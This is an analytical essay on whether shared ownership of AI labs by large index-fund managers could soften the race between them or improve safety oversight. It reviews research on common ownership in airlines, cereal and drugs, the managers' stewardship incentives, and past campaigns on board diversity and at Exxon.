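Asking every lab to do more safety research would reduce the risk much less than also asking them all to slow down. When Gan raises the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% at all three labs, they respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If the labs also follow a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed.

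## Is there evidence that shared owners change how companies compete?

Economists have found signs that shared owners weaken competition in some industries, but they disagree about how reliable those signs are. The best-known result, that common ownership raised air fares, depends on how researchers measure ownership and control. None of the studies is about safety, but those on research spending are more relevant to AI. They suggest that shared owners can either raise or lower that spending.

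### The dispute over air fares

*Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) studied fares on US domestic routes from 2001 to 2014. Airlines suit this kind of study because each route is a separate market, and an airline may share owners with its rival on one route but not on another.

The measure of common ownership takes every pair of airlines on a route, multiplies their market shares by the weight that one airline puts on the other's profits, and adds up the results. Suppose two airlines split a route equally and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's profits. The calculation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, counted once for each airline, which gives 0.25. Economists multiply this by 10,000 to get 2,500 points, which they add to the 5,000 points the route has from being split equally between two airlines. The average route had about 2,000 points from common ownership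 in late 2014. The US antitrust guidelines of 2010 presumed that a merger would harm competition if it added 200 points in a concentrated market.

Azar and colleagues followed each route over time and estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a lot in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, so investors probably hadn't just bought into airlines whose routes were about to get busier. The effect came from each airline's two largest shareholders. When Azar and colleagues recalculated their measure of common ownership as if only shareholders outside the top ten had any control, it no longer predicted fares.

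They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. Airline shares were a tiny part of both firms' portfolios, so expected air fares can hardly have motivated the deal, but it increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. The fares that followed imply that common ownership as a whole raised ticket prices by 10% to 12%, and that the deal itself raised them by about 0.5%. The estimates for individual years were statistically significant for early 2012 and early 2014, but not for 2010, 2011 or 2013.

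Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, objected that the measure of common ownership mixes ownership with market shares. An airline that cuts its fares wins passengers, so fares affect market shares, and the measure could be correlated with fares even if owners had no influence. They tested this by replacing one component at a time. The correlation with fares was still strong when they combined true market shares with made-up ownership, but it disappeared when they used true ownership and held market shares at their values from an earlier date.

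In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), the original team of Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found a flaw in the second test. Suppose two airlines each have half the market on a route and one leaves. The test sets the departing airline's share to zero but keeps the other's at 50%, although it now has the whole route. The "frozen" measure therefore falls whenever an airline leaves, even if ownership hasn't changed. When the team tracked ownership only among airlines present in two successive quarters, common ownership again predicted higher fares, by more than in their first study.

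That answers the main objection to the correlation, but it doesn't prove that common ownership caused the higher fares, since investors may have had other reasons to buy into certain airlines. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they accept that their estimates shrink if they assume shareholders lose control of an airline when it goes bankrupt, though they don't think the critics' version of that assumption is plausible. The assumption matters because at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters in the study.

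The result also depends on the source of the ownership data. Lewis and Chugh (2019), in *Common Ownership and Airlines*, repeated the analysis as economists at the US Justice Department, using a second dataset from the same provider. In the original data, an extra 1,000 points of common ownership was associated with fares about 2.9% higher. In the second dataset, the figure was 1.6% using investors' names as listed, and between −0.3% and 0.1% in three versions that grouped related investors. The second dataset covers more investors but doesn't record their voting rights, so neither source is clearly better.

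Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street is associated with lower air fares, and common ownership by other shareholders with higher ones. In their theory, owners who hold shares in many industries can gain when one industry produces more and charges less, because companies in the others benefit. An AI company that took account of such owners might therefore build more, contrary to the hope that index-fund managers will slow AI down. The air-fare finding is hard to reconcile with the study of BlackRock's 2009 purchase, because that purchase made one of the three managers bigger and seemed to raise fares.

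### Cereal and other industries

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, avoided the disputed measure. They used data from shop scanners between 2007 and 2017 to estimate how readily shoppers switch from one breakfast cereal to another. They then proceeded in three steps:

1. They calculated the markup that each company would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup it would charge if it put the theoretical weights on its rivals' profits.
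2. They subtracted each markup from the actual price, which gave two estimates of what the cereal cost to make.
3. They checked which estimate behaved like a real cost. The cost of making Rice Krispies should depend on the price of rice, but not on how much local shoppers earn.

The estimates based on companies' own profits did better. For example, a charitable foundation with few other investments owned over 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017. In theory, Kellogg's should therefore have competed harder than its rivals, but Backus and colleagues found that it had relatively high profit margins.

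The cereal study could rule out that companies act on 30% or more of the incentives that common ownership gives them, but it couldn't distinguish a smaller effect from none. If AI companies were like cereal companies, the weight of 0.49 that theory gives for an AI company whose founder has no extra votes would really be no more than about 0.15. In the three-lab version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a weight of 0.15 would reduce the risk of disaster from 67% to 61%, while a weight of 0.49 would reduce it to 35%.

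Backus and colleagues also ran the simpler kind of analysis used for airlines and found that an extra 1,000 points of common ownership was associated with cereal prices 3% to 4% *lower*. They take this as a sign that the measure is unreliable when companies sell different products and compete on price, not as evidence that common ownership makes cereal cheaper.

Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2021), in *Common ownership and competition in product markets*, compared industries and found no consistent link between common ownership and profitability, prices or other forms of competition. Their estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error, so the result wasn't simply due to a lack of data. But comparing industries has its own problem, because an industry's structure and its profits influence each other. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in their research review *Common Ownership*, say that economists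 have generally discredited this approach. Tecu also co-wrote the airline study.

Critics of that study wrote a rival review, *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023), which relies on earlier work by Lowry and Katharina Lewellen about mergers between fund managers. Such mergers look like good natural experiments. If one manager owns a large block of shares in one carmaker and a second manager owns a block in another, merging the two managers gives the carmakers a common owner. Researchers can then compare these carmakers with companies that gained no common owner from the merger.

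Lewellen and Lowry showed that the comparison is often flawed. The largest mergers of investment managers, including BlackRock's, happened around the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and researchers often took their comparison companies from other industries. The companies that gained common owners tended to be growing faster and did better after the crisis, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of common ownership. When Lewellen and Lowry used more suitable comparisons, they found no effect on profitability, research spending or mergers between companies. This criticism applies less to the airline study because it compares routes within one industry, though it also uses BlackRock's 2009 deal.

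Of the 29 studies that Gerardi and colleagues list, 24 report some effect. Many of the 24 have the flaws that Lewellen and Lowry describe, and several are about accounting or insider trading instead of competition, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. *Common Institutional Ownership and Product Market Threats* (Kini, Lee and Shen, 2023), one of the few to use the better methods, found that common ownership generally increased competition instead of reducing it, and also increased product development and investment.

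*A Tale of Two Networks*, by Ederer and Pellegrino, estimates that shared ownership cost the whole economy between 3.5% and 13.2% of the total gains to customers and companies in 2021, depending on how much control large shareholders have. But these estimates rest on the disputed assumption that companies act on their shareholders' wider interests, so they can't show whether companies do.

### Research and new products

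Common ownership can discourage research that might take customers from a rival with the same owners, and encourage research that the rival might learn from. The table shows two made-up projects that each cost $100 million, for a company that puts a weight of 0.5 on its rival's profit.

| Project | Profit for the company, before the cost | Change in the rival's profit | Value to the company with shared owners | Funded with separate owners? | Funded with shared owners? |
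|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival can't copy it | $110m | −$30m | $95m | Yes | No |
| Rival can copy it | $95m | +$20m | $105m | No | Yes |

Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz found that common ownership among US companies was associated with less innovation when the companies had similar products and more innovation when they had similar technology, according to Ederer and Tecu.

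AI labs have similar products and similar technology, so the theory doesn't predict whether common ownership would speed up their research or slow it down. The effect probably depends on how quickly ideas spread. Shared owners have a reason to want more research if rivals can reproduce a new training method within months, and less if a lab can keep the method secret and use it to win customers.

Drug development is the clearest case of owners deliberately holding back research. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor studied venture capital firms that own stakes in several drug start-ups. Ederer and Tecu report that when one start-up falls behind, the shared investor may hold back its projects, withhold money or redirect its research. The evidence suggests that this makes innovation more efficient, presumably because fewer companies duplicate each other's work. An investor with that much control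 over several AI labs might be able to stop them racing. But venture capital firms sit on start-ups' boards and decide whether to give them more money, and index-fund managers do neither at the big AI companies.

Common ownership may also keep new competitors out. When a brand-name drug loses its legal protection, makers of generic drugs can sell cheap copies, which can cut the brand's revenue by up to 90%, according to the American Economic Association's *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (2026). Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol found that generic makers are significantly less likely to enter a market when they share owners with the brand-name company.

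A similar effect in AI could make the race safer by reducing the number of competing labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two labs with separate owners run a 50% risk of disaster, compared with 67% for three. But the companies in the drug study were deciding whether to enter a market, while the main AI labs are already competing. New labs usually start with private money, over which index-fund managers have no say.

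Common ownership may also affect what kind of research companies do. *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that it encourages automation. The evidence comes from mergers between investment firms, so its strength depends on how well the researchers chose the companies for comparison.

### How would shareholders' interests reach executives?

In a 2017 paper, BlackRock dismissed the idea that it raises prices, calling the supposed mechanism "vague and implausible", according to IESE Insight, a business school publication. Researchers have since looked for a mechanism in executives' pay, shareholders' passivity and shareholders' talks with companies.

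The best evidence concerns executive pay. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz measured chief executives' incentives by how much their wealth rises with the value of their company. On average, these incentives were 10.5% weaker at a company at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at one at the 25th. So if a 1% rise in the share price earned the chief executive of the second company $1 million, the same rise would earn the chief executive of the first about $895,000.

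In the model, strong incentives make executives cut costs, and a company with lower costs charges less and takes customers from its rivals. Shareholders who also own the rivals have less reason to insist on such incentives, so they approve generous pay that depends little on performance. Competition can therefore weaken without anyone telling executives to go easy on rivals.

The result held up when Antón and colleagues looked at companies whose rivals had just joined the S&P 500, which increases common ownership. But the comparison companies came from other industries, the weakness that Lewellen and Lowry criticise. Gerardi and colleagues also cite the law professor David Walker, who points out that pay committees have little short-term control over an executive's total wealth. They have more control over whether pay depends on beating rivals, and such pay has become more common.

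Shareholders could also soften competition by leaving executives alone. Winning customers often takes unpleasant work, such as a price war or a risky new product, and executives may avoid it if their shareholders don't demand it. Some activist investors push companies to compete harder with each other, but Azar and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that large diversified fund managers do.

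BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all voted against the activist Nelson Peltz, who wanted a board seat at the chemical company DuPont and reportedly planned to increase its sales. Ederer and Tecu suggest that some of the extra sales would have come from rivals that the three managers also owned. The votes are consistent with a wish to protect those rivals, but they don't prove it, because the managers rarely back activists at any company. The risk of a takeover also limits how much executives can let a company underperform.

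Direct talks are the most obvious channel and the hardest to document. Ederer and Tecu cite a study by Nathan Shekita that collected 30 cases of intervention by common owners. In some, investors used earnings calls to urge airlines to cut capacity. But Gerardi and colleagues know of no evidence that common owners have pressed companies to compete less, and think the risk of an antitrust lawsuit would deter them. They add that an investor with large blocks of shares in two rivals rarely sits on both boards.

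Common ownership may also make illegal agreements more likely. *Common Ownership and Collusion* (Abraham, Ederer and Marvao, 2026) found that companies with higher profit weights were more likely to join cartels and that their cartels lasted longer. But the link came mostly from pairs in which the company with the high weight joined a cartel and the other did not. If shareholders were bringing the two companies together, one would expect both to join.

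### Would softer competition make AI safer?

An airline that competes less aggressively flies fewer passengers at higher fares. An AI company could similarly charge more for its models, and it might then need fewer chips to serve customers. If it used the spare chips to train a stronger model, competition would be softer and the technology would advance faster.

A cut in research wouldn't necessarily help either. A company that wanted to save money might cut safety research first, because it brings in less revenue than a better product. Common ownership could protect some of that work, since shared owners have more reason to pay for research that rivals can copy. A method that makes models less likely to deceive people would be worth more to an investor in five AI companies if all five used it. But this is an inference from the studies of innovation, which didn't separate safety research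 from other research.

Executives who face little pressure can't tell what their shareholders want them to do with that freedom. One might test a model for three more months, while another might release it on time with less testing because nobody was checking. A fund manager that wanted the longer test would have to ask for it, and the company could refuse. Economists have looked for softer competition in airlines and cereal, but that effect doesn't depend on shareholders asking for anything, so evidence for it wouldn't show that fund managers can obtain a particular safety measure.

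Common ownership also has the least influence through executive pay at companies where founders have the most control. Mark Zuckerberg's fortune depends on his Meta shares, whatever pay package the other shareholders approve, and index-fund managers have no vote on executive pay at OpenAI. If common ownership slowed AI companies down without anyone asking them to slow down, the effect should be clearest at Microsoft and Amazon, where the three managers hold about a fifth of the shares and no founder has a majority. Yet Amazon is spending so much on data centres that shareholders have asked what revenue could justify it. Amazon might have spent even more under different owners, but there is no obvious sign of restraint.

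## Do the managers gain enough to pay for close oversight?

If better oversight made a $3 trillion AI company 1% more valuable, a manager whose clients own 9% of it would collect about $1.9 million a year in extra fees. That could pay for a few specialists. But the clients would gain $2.7 billion, so they have a much stronger financial interest in good oversight than the manager does. Legal scholars disagree about how much this gap matters. BlackRock also raises money for data centres in partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, which gives it a business interest in AI that is probably much larger than those fees.

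### What the manager keeps

The $1.9 million comes from three steps:

1. A 1% gain at a $3 trillion company is worth $30 billion to all its shareholders.
2. Clients who own 9% of the shares gain $2.7 billion.
3. A yearly fee of 0.07% on $2.7 billion is $1.89 million.

The manager collects this every year as long as the gain lasts and the clients stay. Over ten years it adds up to $18.9 million, or 0.7% of the clients' gain.

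Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that managers spend too little on stewardship because they keep so little of the gain. Clients would want the manager to keep spending as long as each extra dollar brought them more than a dollar. But a manager that pays the whole cost and keeps 0.7% of the gain loses money on any extra dollar that brings clients less than about $143 (1 ÷ 0.007).

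The gap between the clients' gain and the manager's matters most when success is unlikely. If a year of close attention to one company has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the 1% gain, that chance is worth $27 million to the clients and $189,000 to the manager. The manager's share is less than the $300,000 a year that Bebchuk and Hirst estimate a single stewardship employee costs.

The table repeats the calculation for each manager, using its stake in Microsoft and the average fees that Bebchuk and Hirst report for 2019.

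| Manager | Stake | Clients' gain from a 1% rise at a $3 trillion company | Average yearly fee | Extra fees per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 9.7% | $2.9bn | 0.09% | $2.6m |
| BlackRock | 8.1% | $2.4bn | 0.30% | $7.3m |
| State Street | 4.1% | $1.2bn | 0.17% | $2.1m |

These averages include some expenses and are higher than what a basic index fund charges. *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (Kahan and Rock, 2020) reports that Vanguard's S&P 500 fund charged as little as 0.04%. Vanguard is also unusual because its funds own it and it doesn't aim to make a profit. Bebchuk and Hirst suggest that its leaders want it to grow instead.

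Competition between index funds doesn't give managers more reason to pay for close oversight. If Vanguard paid for experts who made Microsoft more valuable, every fund tracking the same index would gain by the same percentage, so Vanguard couldn't attract savers by offering better returns than its rivals. If it raised its fee to cover the experts' salaries, its clients would earn less than its rivals' clients.

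### How many people do the work?

BlackRock's main stewardship team had more than 60 people in January 2026, up from 16 in 2009, according to BlackRock (2026). The table compares its 2025 workload with Vanguard's, which comes from Vanguard's *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report*. The other staff numbers are Bebchuk and Hirst's from 2019, and the costs are based on an assumed $300,000 a person.

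| | BlackRock, main team | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 60 (2026) | 21 (2019) | 12 (2019) |
| Estimated yearly staff cost | $18m | $6.3m | $3.6m |
| Companies where it voted | 12,389 (2025) | 13,432 (2025) | |
| Items voted on | 154,644 (2025) | 190,710 (2025) | |
| Companies it talked to | 1,811 (2025) | 1,336 (2025) | |

In 2019, each manager's stewardship staff cost less than 0.2% of the fees it earned from managing shares. BlackRock's $18 million in stewardship spending works out to about two cents a year for every $10,000 of the $7.7 trillion in listed shares it manages.

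If 60 people each work 250 days a year, BlackRock's team has about 1.2 working days a year for each company. The team spends more time on some companies than others. An outside firm applies BlackRock's guidelines to routine items, and BlackRock's own analysts handle the contentious ones. The companies it met in 2025 made up about 64% of the value of its clients' shares, so the largest companies get most of the attention. Companies asked for most of the meetings.

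Vanguard held 1,931 engagements in 2024, according to its *Investment Stewardship 2024 Annual Report*, and 20% fewer in 2025. It has since divided the work between two new teams. According to Vanguard (2026), the larger team engaged with 263 companies in the first quarter of 2026 and the smaller team with 118.

A specialist AI team would be easier to justify than these averages suggest. Suppose BlackRock hired ten experts at $1 million each. Its clients' shares in Microsoft and Nvidia are worth about $594 billion, so the clients would recover the cost if the team made those two companies 0.002% more valuable. BlackRock would keep only 0.7% of the gain, so it would need a 0.24% increase in their value to recover the cost itself. Preventing one serious scandal might achieve that. At a typical S&P 500 company, where BlackRock's stake was worth $1.6 billion in 2019, no such team could pay for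 itself. The argument that managers have too little to gain is therefore weakest for the giant AI companies.

The reward would be even greater for reducing a danger to the whole market. A 1% gain on all $7.7 trillion would bring BlackRock $54 million a year at a fee of 0.07%. But BlackRock says in its report that it doesn't use stewardship to seek outcomes for whole economies or societies, which it leaves to governments. It also says that it doesn't tell companies how to manage material risks. It judges its meetings by whether they led to better-informed votes or a better understanding of the company, so a meeting about AI can count as a success even if the company changes nothing.

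### Could such a team judge a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To judge one for an AI model, a reader needs to know which tests the developers ran, how hard they tried to make the model misbehave, what they left out and what safeguards will be used with the model. AI companies publish long reports about their main models, but they choose the contents and hold back details that might help attackers or competitors.

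In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. It published the report along with a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A fund manager who read both documents carefully would still have to trust METR on many points. Ten experts could ask sharper questions, but they couldn't rerun the tests without access to the models and the company's internal records.

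Shareholders face a similar problem with company accounts, and they handle it by voting on the auditor and asking whether the directors who oversee the audit are independent, rather than by checking the accounts themselves. A stewardship team could do much the same for AI by asking whether outside testers had real access and enough time before release, whether they could publish bad results, and which directors read them. Checking the answers takes far less technical skill than checking a model. However, standards for testing AI are much less settled than accounting standards, so a company could hire a lenient tester and still give good answers.

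An index-fund manager may not want more access. If Microsoft privately showed BlackRock test results bad enough to move its own share price, insider-trading law could stop anyone at BlackRock who knew of them from trading the shares. Index funds have to trade whenever savers add or withdraw money, so BlackRock would need to keep the information away from its traders.

### Are the incentives weak or strong?

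Kahan and Rock defend the managers, but they agree with Bebchuk and Hirst that a manager keeps only a tiny part of any gain. Their estimate for Vanguard, a fee of 0.064% for ten years, gives almost the same fraction as the calculation above. But while Bebchuk and Hirst compare the manager with an imaginary single owner of all its clients' shares, Kahan and Rock compare it with the real owners, millions of savers who have hardly any reason to study a vote.

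They measure the incentive to study a vote by multiplying the size of the stake, the fraction of the gain the voter keeps, and the chance that its votes decide the result. They assume that this chance rises in proportion to the stake. If we set both Vanguard's stake and its chance of deciding the vote to 1, its incentive is 0.0064, because it keeps only that fraction of the gain. Someone who owned a twelfth as many shares outright would keep the whole gain but be a twelfth as likely to decide the vote, so their incentive would be 1/12 × 1 × 1/12, or 0.0069. At Microsoft, a twelfth of Vanguard's stake is $26 billion, so by this measure Vanguard has about as much reason to study a vote there as a person who owns $26 billion of the shares.

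Kahan and Rock also compared the largest holders of Procter & Gamble in 2017. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had by far the strongest incentives. The public pension fund with the strongest incentive, New York State's, had about a quarter of Vanguard's.

This defence depends heavily on the chance that the managers' votes decide the result. At Meta that chance is zero while Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so by the same formula the managers have no financial reason to study a vote there. The defence is much stronger at Microsoft, where Vanguard and BlackRock together could have reversed a vote in 2025.

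A large manager can also use what it learns at one company when it votes at others. Kahan and Rock think this works well for market-wide standards, such as whether all directors should stand for election every year, but badly for problems that only one company has. They accept that index-fund managers can play only a minimal role in judging an individual company's performance. Requiring outside tests at every AI company looks like a market-wide standard, so a manager's size should help more there than in deciding whether one lab should delay one model.

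Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The New Titans of Wall Street*, see a different incentive, which is competition with stock-pickers for savers' money. Savers can leave an index fund whenever they like, as Fisch and colleagues pointed out in an earlier draft, and some will leave if stock-pickers do better. A stock-picker who expects a scandal at an AI company can sell its shares. Because an index fund has to keep them, its manager has a reason to help prevent the scandal so that the stock-picker doesn't gain an advantage.

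But Kahan and Rock reject this argument too, although they are on the same side of the wider debate. They cite evidence that a fund attracts new money through performance only if it ranks in the top fifth, which index funds rarely do. Bebchuk and Hirst add that when a company improves, some stock-pickers will hold proportionally more of it than the index does, so better stewardship could help those rivals most.

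The law professor Dorothy Lund used similar reasoning in 2018 to argue that passive funds shouldn't vote. In a passage that Kahan and Rock quote, she says that a fund that pays for better governance raises its own costs and improves its competitors' returns. Bebchuk and Hirst don't go as far. They agree with the managers' defenders that stakes this large give the managers meaningful incentives. But they argue that those incentives still fall well short of what clients would want.

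Microsoft's 2025 vote on a request for human rights due diligence gives an idea of what Lund's proposal would do. If all three managers voted every share against the request, removing their votes would have raised support from 26% to 39%. The request would still have failed, but the board would have found the result harder to ignore.

### Do companies behave better when index funds own more of them?

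Research on this question often compares companies near the cutoff between two stock indices. The Russell 1000 contains roughly the 1,000 largest US companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. A company just below the cutoff is among the largest in the Russell 2000, so funds that track that index put a lot of money into it. A company just above the cutoff gets much less because it is among the smallest in the Russell 1000. Two companies of almost the same size can therefore have very different amounts of index-fund ownership.

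Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim used this border in a 2016 study and found that companies with more passive ownership had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights, and performed better in the long run. Davidson Heath and three co-authors also studied companies around the border, but they found that index funds were less likely than actively managed funds to oppose executives on contentious issues, and that greater index-fund ownership led to less independent boards and a weaker link between pay and performance.

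Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the companies to compare. Russell assigns companies to an index by total market value, but weights them within it by the value of their publicly tradable shares. Researchers who use the weights to find companies near the border between two indexes can end up comparing companies that were already different. Appel and colleagues compared companies on either side of the border and controlled for size. Heath and colleagues compared companies that switched indexes with similar ones that stayed.

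The studies also cover different years. Appel and colleagues' data end in 2006, just before Russell changed its rules so that fewer companies near the border would switch. Index funds were smaller then, and many companies still had takeover defences that shareholders could ask them to drop. Both results could be right if index funds are good at spreading simple rules but bad at challenging executives on harder questions. That would fit Kahan and Rock's distinction between market-wide standards and the problems of a single company.

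Neither study provides much direct evidence about Microsoft or Nvidia, which are hundreds of times larger than companies near the border. Board independence and takeover defences can also be assessed without technical judgement.

### Business with the companies they oversee

Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that managers defer too much to executives, partly because they want business from the executives' companies. Many US companies offer staff a 401(k) plan, a retirement account with a menu of funds that the employer chooses. These plans supplied 14% of BlackRock's US client assets in 2017, 17% of State Street's and 20% of Vanguard's. If a manager charging a 0.07% fee lost a plan with $2.7 billion in its funds, it would lose $1.9 million a year, the same amount it would gain from a vote that made a $3 trillion company 1% more valuable.

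There is evidence that such ties affect votes in general. Dragana Cvijanović, Amil Dasgupta and Konstantinos Zachariadis found that fund managers were more likely to side with a company's executives in close votes when they had significant business with that company. Gerald Davis and E. Han Kim found that managers with more corporate clients were friendlier to executives at all companies, including those that weren't clients. Bebchuk and Hirst, who report both studies, think the second pattern does more harm. A manager can stop its sales staff from talking to its stewardship team, but that doesn't help if its voting guidelines are lenient towards every company.

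At least one AI company has been a retirement client. Microsoft's retirement plan offered BlackRock's LifePath funds, so BlackRock had business to lose there. Employees sued over the funds' performance in 2022, and a court dismissed the case. None of this shows that anyone considered that business when voting.

BlackRock has a more direct interest in AI through its part in building data centres. In September 2024 it launched what is now the AI Infrastructure Partnership with Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners, a fund manager that BlackRock bought the following month. Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025. The partners aimed to raise $30 billion from investors, and up to $100 billion including debt. In October 2025 they agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion.

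Funds of this kind charge much more than index funds. If BlackRock earned a 1% annual fee on $30 billion, it would receive $300 million a year, about 160 times the $1.9 million from the 1% gain. Its actual fee income could be well below that, since some partners may pay no fee on their own money. Even so, BlackRock would lose income if AI companies needed fewer data centres, and two of the companies it oversees as a shareholder are its business partners.

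BlackRock has a procedure for conflicts of interest. The head of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, sits on BlackRock's board, so for Cisco's annual meeting in December 2025 BlackRock took its voting recommendations from the adviser Glass Lewis. There is a good case for doing the same at Microsoft and Nvidia. But Glass Lewis applies BlackRock's own guidelines when it makes these recommendations, so the procedure can prevent special treatment for one company but can't correct guidelines that are too lenient towards all of them.

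BlackRock's voting record doesn't show that the partnership changed its votes. BlackRock opposes nearly all environmental and social proposals, but so does Vanguard, which isn't in the partnership. Vanguard supported none of the 241 it considered at US companies in 2025 (Morrison 2026, *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report*). The comparison doesn't rule out an influence on BlackRock either, because a manager that already opposes nearly every proposal could favor a partner without changing many votes.

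Votes on directors offer a better test, since BlackRock opposed management's recommendation in about 10% of director elections worldwide in 2025. If it had become consistently more lenient at Microsoft and Nvidia than at similar companies with similar boards, and only after September 2024, that would be evidence of influence. Outsiders can't test private meetings this way.

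## What happened when the managers did press companies to change?

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have sometimes used their votes on directors to press companies to change. From 2017 they opposed directors at companies with few or no women on the board, and companies soon appointed many more women. In 2021 they helped a tiny activist fund put three directors on the board of the oil company Exxon, but Exxon still expanded its drilling. The managers have since dropped their targets for women on boards, and BlackRock and State Street have pulled back from the main climate coalition.

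### Women on boards

Women held 13% of the board seats at US public companies in 2016. Two pension funds had set up a database of candidates in 2011, and a campaign group had set a voluntary target in 2014, but most boards took little notice.

In March 2017 State Street put up a bronze statue of a girl facing Wall Street's charging bull. It also announced it would vote against the chair of the nominating committee, which picks candidates for the board, at companies that had no women directors and weren't doing anything about it. Vanguard's chief executive asked for "meaningful progress" in an open letter that August, without naming a number. BlackRock said in its February 2018 guidelines that it would normally expect at least two women on every board and might vote against committee members at companies that hadn't taken enough account of diversity.

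Gormley, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity*, checked whether the managers carried out these threats.

| Manager | Directors it targeted | Opposed before the campaign | Opposed during the campaign | Opposed at other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Street | Nominating chairs of boards with no women | About 20% | Nearly 70% (2017) | About 10% |
| BlackRock | Nominating committees of boards with fewer than two women | About 7% | Nearly 30% (2019) | About 3% |
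| Vanguard | All directors on boards with no women | About 9% | 18% (2019) | 5.6% |

Boards might have appointed more women anyway, so Gormley and colleagues compared companies where the three managers held a lot of shares at the end of 2016 with companies where they held few. If the campaigns worked, boards should have changed most where the managers had the most votes. The calculation goes like this:

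1. Each extra percentage point that the managers owned in 2016 went with a rise of about 0.3 points in women's share of the board by 2019.
2. The managers owned 13% of the average company, which gives 3.9 points.
3. Women's share rose by 6.6 points in all, from 13.1% to 19.7%, so the campaigns account for 59% of the rise.

The figure falls to 35% if large companies, where the managers own more, were changing faster for other reasons. But the timing suggests that the campaigns mattered. State Street's stake in a company began to predict new women directors in 2017, while BlackRock's and Vanguard's began to only in 2018, after their own campaigns had started. The "Me Too" movement, which took off in October 2017, can't easily explain that order.

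Hardly any of these directors faced a rival candidate, so a vote against them rarely threatened their seats, but it may have hurt their careers. Directors whom at least one of the managers opposed in 2017 or 2018 sat on an average of 1.51 public company boards in 2016 and 1.32 in 2019, a larger fall than other directors had. In 2018, the proxy adviser ISS announced a similar voting policy and credited State Street and BlackRock. The ISS policy spread the pressure to companies where the managers owned little.

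Boards had long complained of a shortage of qualified women. When the managers pressed them, they looked beyond the people they already knew, and the women they appointed were much less likely to have a past connection to the chief executive. Women also gained influence on boards, becoming more likely to lead committees at companies where index managers held large stakes.

The campaign took little effort because the women on a board are easy to count and the managers could apply one rule to thousands of companies. Gormley and colleagues warn that rules that are easy to check may not suit every company. Their estimate of the campaign's effect was about half as large at companies with dual-class shares, and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence because only 6.7% of the companies had such shares, but it is what one would expect if the managers' influence came from their votes.

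*Board Diversity* (Sasfai, Mencher and Flynn, 2025) describes how BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street withdrew their board diversity targets in early 2025. BlackRock had wanted boards to aim for 30% diversity, and State Street for 30% women. BlackRock and Vanguard may still oppose directors at companies far outside the norm, while State Street now leaves the matter to nominating committees. A federal appeals court had recently struck down the Nasdaq exchange's diversity rules, and the Trump administration had issued orders against diversity programmes.

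Women's share of newly elected directors at Russell 3000 companies fell from 42% in 2022 to 33% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures in Fortune (2025). The managers can't be the only cause of the drop. At S&P 500 companies, the share of new directors who were women or from racial minorities had been falling since 2022, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), partly because boards were recruiting more current and former chief executives. But Josh Ramer, who runs the data firm PeopleReturn, told Reuters that executives felt much less pressure once the big investors stopped mentioning the subject.

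The share of board seats held by women has barely changed so far. *Q1 2026 Equilar Gender Diversity Index* (Chen, 2026) reports that women held 29.9% of Russell 3000 seats in early 2026, down from 30.3% a year earlier. Directors usually stay for years, so the results of a campaign can last after it ends. But an AI company that agreed to outside testing under pressure could drop the testing with its next model.

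### How a fund with 0.02% of Exxon won three seats

The activist fund Engine No. 1 started in December 2020 with about $250 million and owned 0.02% of Exxon. It chose a good moment, because Exxon lost a record $22.4 billion that year and had dropped out of the Dow Jones index after 92 years, Fortune reported. Large shareholders were already unhappy. BlackRock and Vanguard had backed a climate-risk proposal in 2017, and BlackRock had opposed some of the board's candidates in 2020, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021).

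Engine No. 1 proposed four directors for Exxon's board, arguing that the company's strategy had produced poor returns, that its outside directors knew too little about energy, and that it was adapting too slowly to a world that would use less oil. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott, 2021) reports that ISS recommended three of the four and thought the core of the case was operating performance. But The National reported that Exxon's talks with large investors before the vote were mostly about reaching net zero emissions by 2050. The same candidates could appeal both to shareholders worried about returns and to those worried about the climate.

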